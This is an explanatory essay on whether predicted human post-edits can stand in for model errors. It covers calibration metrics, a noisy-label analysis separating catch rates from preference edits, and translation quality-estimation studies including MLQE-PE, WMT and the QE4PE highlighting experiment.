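# Using predicted human edits to teach a model where it is wrong

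## Three different questions: will it be edited, is it wrong, does the model know

Language models draft translations, program code, clinical notes and emails, and people correct the drafts before using them. Each correction leaves a record of the draft and the final version. Developers can train a model on these records to predict which parts of a new draft a person would change, then treat those parts as probably wrong. This assumes that people change what is wrong and leave alone what is right. How well that assumption holds varies a good deal between kinds of work.

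Suppose a writing assistant drafts "The meeting is on Tuesday at 3 pm" and the user sends "The team meeting is on Thursday at 3 pm". A comparison program splits the draft into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and lines up the two versions so that as many tokens as possible match. It labels the draft tokens that match "kept" and those the user replaced or deleted "changed". Insertions need a separate rule because an added word has no token in the draft to label. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, label program code this way and count a token as kept only if it matches the final version and nothing new comes directly before it. Under that rule, "meeting" counts as changed because the user added "team" before it.

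Now suppose that the meeting really is on Thursday, but starts at 4.

| Token in the draft | The | meeting | is | on | Tuesday | at | 3 | pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the edit | kept | changed | kept | kept | changed | kept | kept | kept |
| Wrong? | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The rows disagree in two places. The word "meeting" was not wrong, but the user replaced it with a phrase they preferred. The "3" was wrong, but the user missed it. Even where the rows agree, the label leaves out the reason. The model may have misread the calendar, or the user may have moved the meeting by telephone. In the second case, the change to "Tuesday" is an ungrounded edit, which means it uses information the model never had.

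The same thing happens with real model output. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's Codex model for a program that writes a number in base 7, where 100 becomes 202. The program added an extra "0" to every answer. If a programmer deletes that "0" from the code, the program passes every test supplied with the task but still fails on one edge case that the tests leave out. If the programmer stops there, all the remaining code is labelled "kept", even though it is still faulty.

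### Four terms

The *edit likelihood* of a token, line or sentence is the probability that a person will change or delete it. The simplest way to estimate it is to count how many people do so. If six programmers correct the same draft and four of them delete the "0", its edit likelihood is about 0.67. A draft that nobody has corrected yet requires an *edit model*, which predicts edit likelihood from what people did to similar drafts. The edit model is usually separate from the model that wrote the draft.

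*Generation probability*, a different quantity, is the probability a language model gave a token when picking it from all possible next tokens. The model computes it while writing, so it is readily available, but it is an unreliable sign of error. A low probability often means only that there were many good ways to continue. A programmer could give a new variable any of a dozen names, so each name gets a small share of the probability, and none of them is a mistake. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, a model can also produce fluent, statistically plausible text that is false, with high probability throughout.

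*Self-knowledge* here means a model's ability to identify which of its own outputs, or which parts of them, are likely to be wrong. A model has it if some signal it can produce, such as a stated confidence, varies with its actual errors. The term doesn't imply awareness. A separate edit model that performs well is not evidence that the writing model has self-knowledge, because the skill may lie entirely in the edit model.

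The "3" in the e-mail is wrong, but the user probably won't change it. Whether the model that wrote it can detect the error depends on whether the invitation was in its input. If the input included the text "4 pm", the model could find the mistake on a second look. Otherwise, the most one could hope for is a signal that the hour was a guess.

The second question, whether the output is wrong, needs a standard that does not depend on the editor, such as a test the program must pass or a calendar entry. Gros and Devanbu prefer to say that output does not match the user's intent, since a capable model can produce a bad result when the request is unclear. "Wrong" is shorter, and is adequate if someone can check the output without looking at the edits.

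### Calibration and its measures

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong about any one day. The test comes over many days: of all those with a 30% forecast, about 30% should turn out wet, and the same should hold for 10%, 80% and every other figure. Forecasts that pass this test are calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for a model that sorts things into classes:

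P(prediction is correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, then, 80 should be correct.

Calibration always refers to a particular event. A forecaster who is perfectly calibrated about rain could still be badly calibrated about umbrellas, even though the two tend to appear together. Similarly, if a perfectly calibrated edit model gives each token in a group a 30% chance of being edited, people will change 30% of them, but the share that are wrong may be different.

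The usual summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts N predictions into bins by their stated probability (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by the number of predictions nₘ in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |observed frequencyₘ − average stated probabilityₘ|

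Zero is perfect. The *Brier score* works on single predictions. It is the mean squared distance between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better, but how low a lazy forecaster can get depends on how common the event is. Someone who states the base rate r every time, and nothing else, scores r × (1 − r). If people change 5% of tokens, a program that prints "5%" beside every token gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks splendid and is worth nothing. The *Brier skill score* corrects for this by measuring the improvement over the lazy forecast:

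Brier skill score = (r(1 − r) − Brier score) / r(1 − r)

A score of 0 means no improvement, 1 means perfection, and a negative score means that the base rate alone would have done better.

Three hypothetical forecasters predict rain for the same 100 days, 30 of which turn out wet. The first gives a 30% chance every day. The other two pick out the same 20 days as having a higher risk of rain. It rains on 18 of those days and on 12 of the other 80.

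| Forecaster | Forecast for the 20 days | Forecast for the 80 days | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Picks the days, states the right figures | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Picks the days, states timid figures | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.178 | 0.15 |

A forecaster that always predicts the base rate has a perfect ECE but is useless. Gros and Devanbu call the equivalent in a model "bucket collapse", where every prediction falls into one bin. This is a good reason to distrust an ECE reported without a skill score.

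The timid forecaster has a more curable complaint. The days are in the right order and only the numbers are off. *Platt scaling* repairs exactly this. It takes the score z behind each probability (the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), if nothing else is to hand) and computes a new probability

q = σ(az + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The number a stretches or squeezes the scores, and b shifts them. You fit both on cases with known outcomes, without changing the underlying model. With a = 3.14 and b = −0.46, the timid forecaster's 0.70 becomes 0.90 and 0.40 becomes 0.15. Temperature scaling fits only a, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as the special case b = 0.

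As long as a is positive, Platt scaling doesn't change which of two cases ranks higher, because σ(az + b) rises whenever z rises. A measure that depends only on order, such as the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a randomly chosen changed token has a higher score than a randomly chosen kept one), therefore stays the same. A negative a would reverse the whole ranking, and a = 0 would give every case the same probability, so no choice of a and b can swap one pair and leave the rest in place.

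### Why a likely edit need not be a likely error

There are two ways for a token to end up changed. It was wrong and the editor caught it, or it was not wrong and the editor changed it anyway. Call the probability that an editor changes a wrong token the *catch rate*, and the probability that an editor changes a token that is not wrong the *preference-edit rate*. Adding up the two ways gives

P(edit) = P(wrong) × catch rate + P(not wrong) × preference-edit rate

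This equation is the law of total probability, but it is difficult to use because every quantity in it is specific to one token in one context. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the same equation for the more general problem of learning from labels when some have been flipped. Here, the true label is whether the token is wrong, and the observed label is whether it was changed. A missed error flips the label from wrong to unchanged, and an edit made for taste flips it from not wrong to changed. The chance of a flip may differ from item to item.

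Token A is like the "3" in the e-mail. It looks plausible, checking it means opening the calendar, and hardly anyone changes a correct time for style. Token B is a word that any reader can judge from the text alone, and quite a few readers would phrase it differently.

| | P(wrong) | Catch rate | Preference-edit rate | Wrong and changed | Not wrong and changed | P(edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
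| Token A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Token B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.140 |

Token A is eight times as likely to be wrong as token B, but B is nearly three times as likely to be edited. Someone who treats edit likelihood as a sign of error will check B and trust A.

Even with unlimited data and perfect calibration, the edit model would give A 0.052 and B 0.14, because those are the true edit probabilities. Platt scaling, or any other rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, would still leave B above A, even if it were fitted on tokens that an expert had checked for errors.

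The "kept" labels are also misleading. Among tokens like A that editors leave alone, 0.36 / 0.948, or 38%, are wrong, barely below the 40% before editing. For tokens like B, the share is about 0.6%. Both kinds enter the training data as "kept", with equal weight. If the writing model learns from these labels to state how doubtful each token is, it will learn to put about 5% on A, which is how often editors change such tokens, even though 40% of them are wrong.

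One can run the equation backwards:

P(wrong) = (P(edit) − preference-edit rate) / (catch rate − preference-edit rate)

For A this gives 0.032 / 0.08 = 0.40, and for B 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05, as it should. But the calculation needs both rates for each token, and an ordinary editing record contains neither. To measure a catch rate, someone has to identify errors independently, for instance by planting them or having a second person check the text against the facts, and then count how many the editors changed. The method fails when the two rates are equal, because P(wrong) then drops out of the first equation and the edits carry no information about errors.

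A single cut-off on edit likelihood has the same weakness. Suppose we want to flag every token with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Under the equation, the matching cut-off is 0.036 for a token with A's rates and 0.26 for one with B's. Only token A exceeds its cut-off, but any shared cut-off low enough to flag A would also flag B.

There is a simple case in which the two rankings agree. If the catch rate and the preference-edit rate are the same for all tokens, and the catch rate is the higher of the two, then for any two tokens

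difference in P(edit) = (catch rate − preference-edit rate) × difference in P(wrong)

and the token more likely to be wrong is always the one more likely to be edited. Give both tokens a catch rate of 0.60 and a preference-edit rate of 0.05, and A comes out at 0.27 and B at about 0.08. The order is right and the figures are too close together, squeezed into the range from 0.05 to 0.60. That is the timid forecaster's complaint again, and a small set of checked tokens is enough to treat it.

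The rates don't have to be constant. Menon and colleagues prove that the order also holds if flips are most common where the truth is most in doubt and become rarer towards either extreme, provided that the sum of the catch rate and the preference-edit rate does not fall as tokens become more likely to be wrong. Their motivating example is a human annotator who makes mistakes on hard cases and gets easy ones right. That is reasonable for handwritten digits, but less so for the output of a language model, where the worrying errors look like the text around them. The two rates add up to 1.00 for token B and 0.12 for token A.

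Whether edit likelihood can stand in for error therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of work. The answer depends on how much the two rates vary from token to token, and above all on whether the catch rate is lowest where errors are most common. Vasconcelos and colleagues noted this problem with their own proposal: if people never edit a certain kind of mistake, an edit model won't mark it.

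### Why edits attract trainers all the same

The first advantage of edits is that ordinary use produces many of them, and nobody has to pay for them. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company trains its models from 24 April 2026 on interaction data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out; business and enterprise customers are exempt. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* lists "outputs accepted or modified by the user" among this data, and an edit model needs exactly this kind of data.

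An edit also marks a specific place and usually supplies a replacement, whereas a thumbs-down on a forty-line program with one bad line doesn't identify that line.

The third attraction is that the editor has a stake in the result. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the standard way of collecting human feedback, in which a company hires annotators to pick the better of two answers and then has to check their work. A user who is about to send the e-mail has a reason to get it right, so Misra and colleagues assume that edits are of reasonable quality. The argument has some force, though less than it seems to. The user's stake should raise the catch rate for errors they can see, but it does little for errors that take an hour to verify. It probably also raises the preference-edit rate, because people who care about a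 text also care how it sounds.

Misra and colleagues show that a single edit can be used to train a model in three ways. The model can imitate the final version, learn to prefer the final version over the draft, or learn to predict the size of the edit and then keep it small. A predictor of edit size is an edit model for the whole response at once. Machine translation has long had a measure of edit size, the human-targeted translation edit rate, which divides the number of edits by the length of the text and counts edits whether or not they fix an error.

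The cost also brings back the problem of token A in another form. Misra and colleagues set it to zero whenever the user changes nothing, and they define the best model as one that keeps expected cost low without straying too far from the starting model. The cost is therefore zero for a draft with an error nobody notices, but above zero for a correct draft that the user rewords. This may be an acceptable target for an assistant meant to save its user work, but a model that uses the cost to learn where it is wrong will learn only about the errors its users catch.

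## Post-edited translations as labels: what they record and how far translators agree

Translators corrected machine output long before language models could write e-mails, so machine translation has some of the oldest edit models. Before modeling edits, researchers in the early 2000s tried to estimate the probability that each translated word or sentence was correct. Blatz and colleagues called this confidence estimation in 2004, and *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites their paper for what the field now calls quality estimation. Training such a predictor takes examples of right and wrong output. An easy way to get them was to compare the output with an existing human translation, but this penalizes good translations that use different words.

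Post-editing offered a way round this. If a translator corrects the output itself and stops when it is acceptable, the result stays close to the output, and the differences between them should be the output's errors. In 2006 Snover and colleagues turned this idea into a score, the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER (many papers write "human translation error rate"). During the 2010s, WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, ran contests in predicting post-edits. By then researchers were asking how much work it would take to correct a translation rather than whether it was correct.

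### Turning a post-edit into tags

To label the words, a program, usually Tercom, looks for the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the machine translation into the post-edited version. Words that the translator kept get the tag OK, and words that the translator deleted or replaced get BAD. Each gap between words also gets a tag, which is BAD if the translator inserted something there.

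The score uses the same edits:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + replacements) / words in the post-edited version

*OpenKiwi* (Kepler, Trénous and colleagues, 2019) includes an English sentence that a program translated into German. A translator then corrected the German with 4 insertions, 1 deletion and 3 replacements. The corrected sentence has 12 words, so the machine translation's HTER, the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected sentence, is 8/12, or 66.7%.

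| What the translator did | Words in the machine translation | Words in the post-edited version | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 5 | 5 | OK |
| Replaced | 3 | 3 | BAD |
| Deleted | 1 | 0 | BAD |
| Inserted | 0 | 4 | BAD, on the gap |
| Total | 9 | 12 | |

Four of the nine machine-translated words (44%) are labelled BAD. The other four edits inserted new words into gaps. Several new words can share a gap, so there may be fewer than four BAD gaps.

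OpenKiwi is a free toolkit for training edit models on such tags. In one of its designs, a *predictor* first learns from millions of ordinary translations to guess each word from the source sentence and the words on either side. An *estimator* then learns from post-edits to tag each word OK or BAD, using the predictor's internal features for that word. Another design trains a system to rewrite the draft as a translator would and tags whatever the rewrite changes.

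*Precision* is the share of words flagged by the model that translators changed, and *recall* is the share of changed words that the model flagged. *F1* is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are. WMT's 2018 contest scored models by multiplying the F1 for BAD words by the F1 for OK words. Kepler and colleagues scored 62.7 out of 100 on the output of an older, phrase-based translation system and 44.8 on that of a neural one. The neural training set was only half as large, which may explain part of the drop. I doubt it explains all of it, because neural output is more fluent, so its mistakes stand out less.

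### Large edits to good sentences, small edits to bad ones

Researchers can use the MLQE-PE dataset to compare edits with quality ratings. It has machine translations, mostly of Wikipedia sentences, in eleven language pairs. Professional translators rated each translated sentence from 0 to 100, and other translators post-edited the same translations without seeing the ratings.

One English sentence describes a man who wakes up in a cage and "enjoys rubbing the rusted bars". In the Chinese translation, he rubs a rusted pub. The raters gave the translation 33, which means major mistakes on their scale, but its HTER is only 0.33 because the repair is short. Fomicheva and colleagues present it as a one-word fix, but the editor also changed the verb for "rubbing" from 擦 to 摩擦, which the English glosses translate the same way. Both changes produce a BAD tag, so the tags don't distinguish the mistranslation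 of "bars" from the change of verb.

In another sentence, two fighters battle to a standstill and knock each other into a coma. The Chinese translation was literal but kept the meaning, and raters scored it 73. The editor rewrote it for fluency, so its HTER was 1.00, meaning as many edits as words.

In the pub example, the word tag is right and only the score is misleading, because HTER counts every edit equally. In the fighters example, the tags are misleading too, because they mark words as BAD in a sentence whose meaning was fine.

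Across whole languages, ratings and HTER broadly agree. Within a language, they often don't:

| Language pair | Average rating | Average HTER | Correlation across sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English | 69 | 0.24 | −0.76 |
| Pashto to English | 54 | 0.53 | −0.71 |
| Estonian to English | 60 | 0.29 | −0.61 |
| Nepali to English | 37 | 0.66 | −0.54 |
| Khmer to English | 47 | 0.65 | −0.49 |
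| English to German | 83 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| English to Czech | 67 | 0.26 | −0.41 |
| Sinhala to English | 51 | 0.59 | −0.29 |
| English to Chinese | 63 | 0.23 | −0.21 |
| English to Japanese | 68 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

If edits tracked quality perfectly, the correlations would be near −1. A linear fit on one measure explains 58% of the variation in the other for Romanian and 2% for Japanese (the squared correlations).

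Some of the weakness has more ordinary causes. Nearly all the German translations were good, which leaves little variation to correlate. Ratings are also noisy. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the ten scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of nearly 16 points out of 100. MLQE-PE reduces this noise by averaging up to six ratings per sentence, but each HTER comes from a single post-edit.

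### Edited words and marked errors in the same text

A cleaner test is to have people mark the errors in the same translations instead of fixing them. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) did this for the Estonian and Romanian test sentences of MLQE-PE. Three annotators per language rated each sentence and highlighted the words that justified any rating below perfect. A word counted as an error if most of the annotators highlighted it.

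| Share of translated words | Estonian to English | Romanian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as errors by annotators | 18% | 13% |
| Tagged BAD from post-edits | 26% | 22% |

Even if the editors changed every word that the annotators marked, at least 31% of the BAD words in Estonian (8 of every 26) and 41% in Romanian (9 of every 22) were not marked errors. The equation for edit likelihood turns this into a minimum for the preference-edit rate. The catch rate cannot exceed 1, so

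preference-edit rate ≥ (P(edit) − P(wrong)) / P(not wrong)

which gives 0.08 / 0.82 for Estonian and 0.09 / 0.87 for Romanian, about 10% in both. If the editors missed some errors, the true rate is higher. On the other hand, the annotators had instructions to highlight only the words needed to justify the rating, and the majority vote dropped any word that just one of them chose. A more generous count of errors would lower the minimum.

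Calling these edits "preferences" is also imprecise, because many have nothing to do with taste. Correcting one word can force changes in its neighbours, as when a new noun needs a different verb ending. The alignment program also makes mistakes. One Romanian sentence was translated as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", which the editor changed to "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians". All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", and two of them highlighted "Austria" and "in", but the post-edit labels mark every word as BAD.

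Fomicheva and colleagues explain that the tagging step has no operation for moving a phrase, so moving the date to the front looks like a rewrite. Keeping "Serbian", "troops" and "pursuing" in place takes twelve edits, and so does replacing all ten words and inserting two. The shortest sequence of edits is therefore not unique, and which one is chosen determines whether "Serbian" is labelled a mistake in the training data.

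Marking errors directly avoids this problem, but people also disagree about errors. Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.45 for the Estonian translations and 0.67 for the Romanian ones. Fomicheva and colleagues cite earlier figures of 0.25 to 0.34 for Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which experts also classify each error.

### Six editors, one translation

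A single post-edit cannot show whether a change was one translator's habit or one any translator would have made. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) could tell the two apart for English to Italian and English to Dutch because they had edits from six professional translators per language. These translators had worked without error highlights in an experiment called QE4PE. Sarti and colleagues also used one dataset with a single post-edit per sentence and another in which annotators had marked errors. Across the three datasets, they tested 14 ways of scoring words in 12 translation directions.

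The simplest score is *surprisal*, which is generation probability on another scale:

surprisal = −log p(word | source sentence and earlier words)

A word's surprisal is about 0.1 if the translation model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

*Monte Carlo dropout variance* measures how much the surprisal wobbles. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of a neural network at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one part. Normally developers turn it off once training is over. Sarti and colleagues left it on and ran the translation model ten times over the same finished translation, with a different random part missing each time. That gives ten surprisals s₁ to s₁₀ for every word, with mean s̄, and the score is their variance:

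dropout variance = (1/10) × Σₖ (sₖ − s̄)²

The variance can distinguish two cases with similar surprisal. If a word has a dozen good synonyms, its probability may be low on every run, so the surprisal is high but steady. If the model has learned little about the phrase, the probability may vary widely between runs, depending on which part is missing.

XCOMET is a separate model trained on translations in which people had marked errors. For each word, it estimates the probabilities of no error and of a minor, major or critical error, but it ordinarily reports only the most likely label. If the probabilities for a word are 0.45 for no error, 0.30 for minor, 0.15 for major and 0.10 for critical, the label is "no error", even though the chance of some error is 0.55. Sarti and colleagues therefore added up the three error probabilities and used the total as a confidence-weighted score.

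They compared the methods by *average precision*, which is computed by sorting all words by score, finding the share of changed words from the top of the list through each changed word, and averaging those shares. A random order gives the overall share of changed words, and a perfect order gives 1. XCOMET-XXL is the larger of the two versions they tested.

| Method | Single post-edits | Marked errors | Six editors | Six editors, best F1 |
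|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Dropout variance | 0.47 | not tested | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| XCOMET-XXL, labels only | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| XCOMET-XXL, confidence-weighted | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| One editor against the others | – | – | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The first three columns of figures are average precision. On the six-editor data, the weighted XCOMET score, at 0.33, beats the average human editor, at 0.28, and even the best one, at 0.32. That makes it sound as though a program predicts translators better than other translators do, but average precision is unkind to people. An editor either changes a word or leaves it, so the "ranking" has just two levels. For such a yes-or-no signal,

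average precision = recall × precision + (1 − recall) × share of changed words

An editor with precision and recall of 0.41 would get 0.41 × 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.17 = 0.27, close to the reported 0.28, however well that editor could judge degree. F1 compares yes-or-no decisions directly, and on that measure the average editor leads by 0.41 to 0.37, even though each program's F1 uses the cut-off that best suits the test data.

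Still, 0.41 is not much agreement among professionals. When one translator changed a word, another changed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 12% when the first left it alone. One translator's edit more than triples the chance that another will edit the same word, but the other still leaves it alone most of the time.

The best predictor of edits in this study is a model trained on errors. This is the reverse of using edits to find errors, and it suggests that edits and errors overlap a good deal in translation. The gain from weighting also shows how much information is lost when the labels are used without weights. On one Italian test set, XCOMET's labels marked only 26% to 32% of the words that the editor changed, depending on the version, so a translator who trusted the unmarked words would have overlooked most of those changes.

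### What the number of editors measures

Sarti and colleagues then counted how many of the six editors had changed each word, which gives a direct but coarse estimate of how likely the word is to be edited. They compared each method's scores with counts from one to six editors, and the correlation rose as editors were added for every method they plotted. The rise was steeper for dropout variance than for the other strong methods, and with enough editors dropout variance overtook XCOMET's bare labels. They conclude that the translation model's own uncertainty may be a way to anticipate where translators will disagree.

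One of their examples shows the kinds of edits being counted. The English source is a question about why "people jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps". The model translated the idiom literally, so the Italian means that people "must make an extra jump". All six editors changed something in that phrase, two replaced the opening word "Quindi" ("so"), and one changed "le persone" ("people") to "gli utenti iPhone" ("iPhone users"). None of them changed "installare Google Maps". Dropout variance was highest on the first half of "salto" ("jump"), at 0.59, followed by "devono" ("must"), at 0.41, and was close to zero for the end of the sentence.

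So the model was uncertain in the right place here. The lower counts are harder to interpret. Replacing "Quindi" looks like a stylistic preference. The English sentence doesn't mention the iPhones, so the editor presumably took them from the rest of the post. If the model translated the sentence alone, this edit was ungrounded.

Part of the rise in correlation needs no explanation from translation. One editor's yes or no is a noisy measurement of edit likelihood, and averaging more editors removes noise. If a score has a correlation of ρ with the true edit likelihood, and the labels of any two editors have a correlation of r with each other, then its correlation with the average of k editors is

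ρ × √(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

The agreement figures above imply an r of about 0.29. The factor after ρ is then 0.54 for one editor and 0.84 for six, so the correlation should grow by more than half for any score that is related to edits at all. (Sarti and colleagues used rank correlations, for which this is only approximate.)

Noise alone would raise all the methods in proportion and leave their order unchanged, so it does not explain why dropout variance overtakes XCOMET's labels. Labels with only a few levels may be bad at following a scale from zero to six, a limitation the weighted XCOMET scores do not have.

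Adding editors also doesn't help identify errors that nearly everyone misses, like the "3" in the e-mail. Edits from six hundred translators would only give a more precise estimate of how rarely people change such errors.

There is little evidence here on whether a translation model's own signals can be used to locate its errors. Surprisal and dropout variance both come from the model that wrote the translation, so they could be such signals, and both predict edits better than chance. Only the dataset with marked errors tests whether they predict errors, and there surprisal scored 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a random order. Dropout variance could not be measured on that data because Aya 23, the model that produced those translations, has no dropout.

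### Where word-level prediction stands

By 2025, the WMT contest was taking its word labels from people who mark errors rather than from post-edits. For 14 of that year's 16 language pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA). They highlighted each faulty stretch of text, labelled it minor or major, and then scored the whole passage. The other two pairs used MQM. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, scored programs by how well the characters they highlighted matched those highlighted by the annotators, with half credit for the right place but the wrong severity.

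The best entry, a version of Google's Gemma 3 model trained on earlier annotations, had an average F1 of only 13.5%, and XCOMET-XXL had 12.6%. The ESA languages had a second round of human annotation, and Lavie and colleagues report that its average agreement with the first was 47.5%. But the fourteen figures they list by language average 40%, with a median of 34%.

Either way people are well ahead, but the average hides two very different situations:

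| Language pair | Second human round | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| English to Maasai | 93.4% | 35.4% |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.0% | 20.6% |
| English to Ukrainian | 36.9% | 9.0% |
| English to Chinese | 12.3% | 8.9% |
| English to Japanese | 12.0% | 10.1% |

In Maasai, annotators often marked the whole passage as wrong, and many of the Arabic translations were in the wrong dialect. Such failures are easy to agree on. In Chinese and Japanese, agreement between annotators was barely better than the programs' scores. A predictor cannot be expected to match labels much better than a second person does, so the labels cause much of the difficulty in these two languages.

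The scoring method also matters. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) point out that counting characters gives a long error more weight than a short one, even if both are single mistakes. Averaging F1 over translations has a worse flaw, because many translations contain no errors and a program that flags nothing in them gets full marks. When they randomly deleted errors that a program had found, its average went up. One WMT25 entry found only 6% of the errors in the MQM languages, yet ranked first by this average.

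Perrella and colleagues prefer to pool all the errors, give each the same weight, and award partial credit for partial overlap. On older test sets, where three different people had annotated each translation, their method gave these F1 scores:

| Test set | Two human annotators | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 44% and 41% | 31% |
| English to German, 2023 | 37% and 38% | 32% |
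| English to Chinese, 2022 | 28% and 30% | 30% |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 40% and 42% | 40% |

The best models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B, general-purpose models from 2025 with no special training for the task. The gap is much smaller than in the WMT25 averages, and for Chinese there is almost none. These figures are also a safer guide to human agreement, because the same person may have annotated a translation in both ESA rounds in 2025, and annotators tend to agree with their own earlier marks.

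In 2026, language models moved clearly ahead at scoring whole passages. In the WMT26 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, Gemini 3.6 Flash correlated at 0.74 with human judgements of the differences between translations, compared with 0.54 for XCOMET-XXL. A year earlier, older metrics that compare a translation with a reference had outranked language models on single passages. But a model that scores passages well may still be unable to find the faulty word. Perrella and colleagues note that a program that flags a correct word and misses an error elsewhere can give the same score as one that flags the error.

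The number of labels has also grown. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the WMT26 human evaluation contains 561,481 highlighted errors, about half of them major, in the output of 48 systems. The error-type field is always empty, so the data distinguish a mistranslation from an awkward phrase only by severity.

WMT (2026) also added a task to identify passages that contain no errors and could be released without further human work. Missed errors matter more for this task, and annotators miss many. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, a more thorough annotation method found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while those annotators had marked only 21% of the errors it found.

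With a separate set of ESA annotations, coverage rose to 52%, which suggests that how carefully annotators work matters at least as much as the protocol. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that the thorough method covered only 65% of the errors in that separate set, so it is not a gold standard either.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review and revise existing error annotations, whether their own, a colleague's or a program's. This improved the annotations, mostly because the reviewers found errors that the first pass had missed.

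## Showing translators where errors are predicted: the QE4PE experiment

The obvious use for word-level predictions is to show them to translators, who can then check the marked words first. WMT's contests only compare predictions with labels, so they don't test whether this helps.

Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, tested coloured error predictions with 17 translators working from English to German. In some sentences, the colours came from a real predictor with an F1 of 63.5%. In others, the researchers simulated predictors with F1 scores of 75%, 85% and 95% by flipping some of the correct labels. They concluded that the colours need an F1 of at least 80% to be helpful, which no real predictor of the time achieved. That threshold is high, given that the Italian and Dutch professionals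 in the previous section matched each other's edits with an F1 of only 41%, though on different texts.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with real predictions. The test also shows how much highlights change the edits they are supposed to predict.

### Four groups, one set of texts

The experiment involved 42 professional translators, half working from English to Italian and half from English to Dutch. In each language, three of them post-edited the texts in advance, twelve did the main task and six judged the results. The 24 people in the main task all corrected the same 325 passages, about 6,800 English words of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. They worked under four conditions:

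| Condition | What the translator saw |
|---|---|
| None | The plain translation |
| Consensus | Text that at least two of the three earlier editors had changed |
| XCOMET | Text that XCOMET, the model trained on marked errors, labelled as wrong |
| Uncertainty | Words with high dropout variance in the translation model itself |

Each condition had three translators per language. Sarti and colleagues timed everyone on a warm-up task and then randomly assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator to each condition. This balanced speed across conditions, but three people are too few to average out differences in how much they like to rewrite.

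Sarti and colleagues kept only documents in which XCOMET found between 3 and 20 errors, so the experiment doesn't cover texts in which XCOMET finds few or no errors. They also showed translators XCOMET's plain labels rather than the confidence-weighted scores, which predict edits better.

### Overlap, and the overlap that would have happened anyway

Sarti and colleagues compare highlights (H) with edits (E) by counting characters. The precision of the highlights, P(E|H), is the share of highlighted characters that the translator edited. Their recall, P(H|E), is the share of edited characters that were highlighted. Precision can be low even when a highlight is useful. If a translator changes "traduttore" to the feminine "traduttrice", only the ending changes, so a highlight on the whole word has a recall of 1 but a precision of about 0.3.

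Two likelihood ratios compare highlighted text with the rest:

Λ_E = P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

Λ_H = P(H|E) / P(H|not E)

The first is how many times more likely highlighted text is to be edited than unhighlighted text. The second is how many times more likely edited text is to be highlighted than unedited text. Both are 1 if the highlights are unrelated to the edits.

Suppose a translation has 200 characters, 40 of them highlighted. One translator sees the highlights and edits 20 characters, 12 of them highlighted. Another sees the same translation without highlights and edits 10 characters, 4 of which were highlighted for the first translator.

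| | Translator who saw the highlights | Translator who saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Edits inside the highlights | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Edits elsewhere | 8 of 160 | 6 of 160 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.10 |
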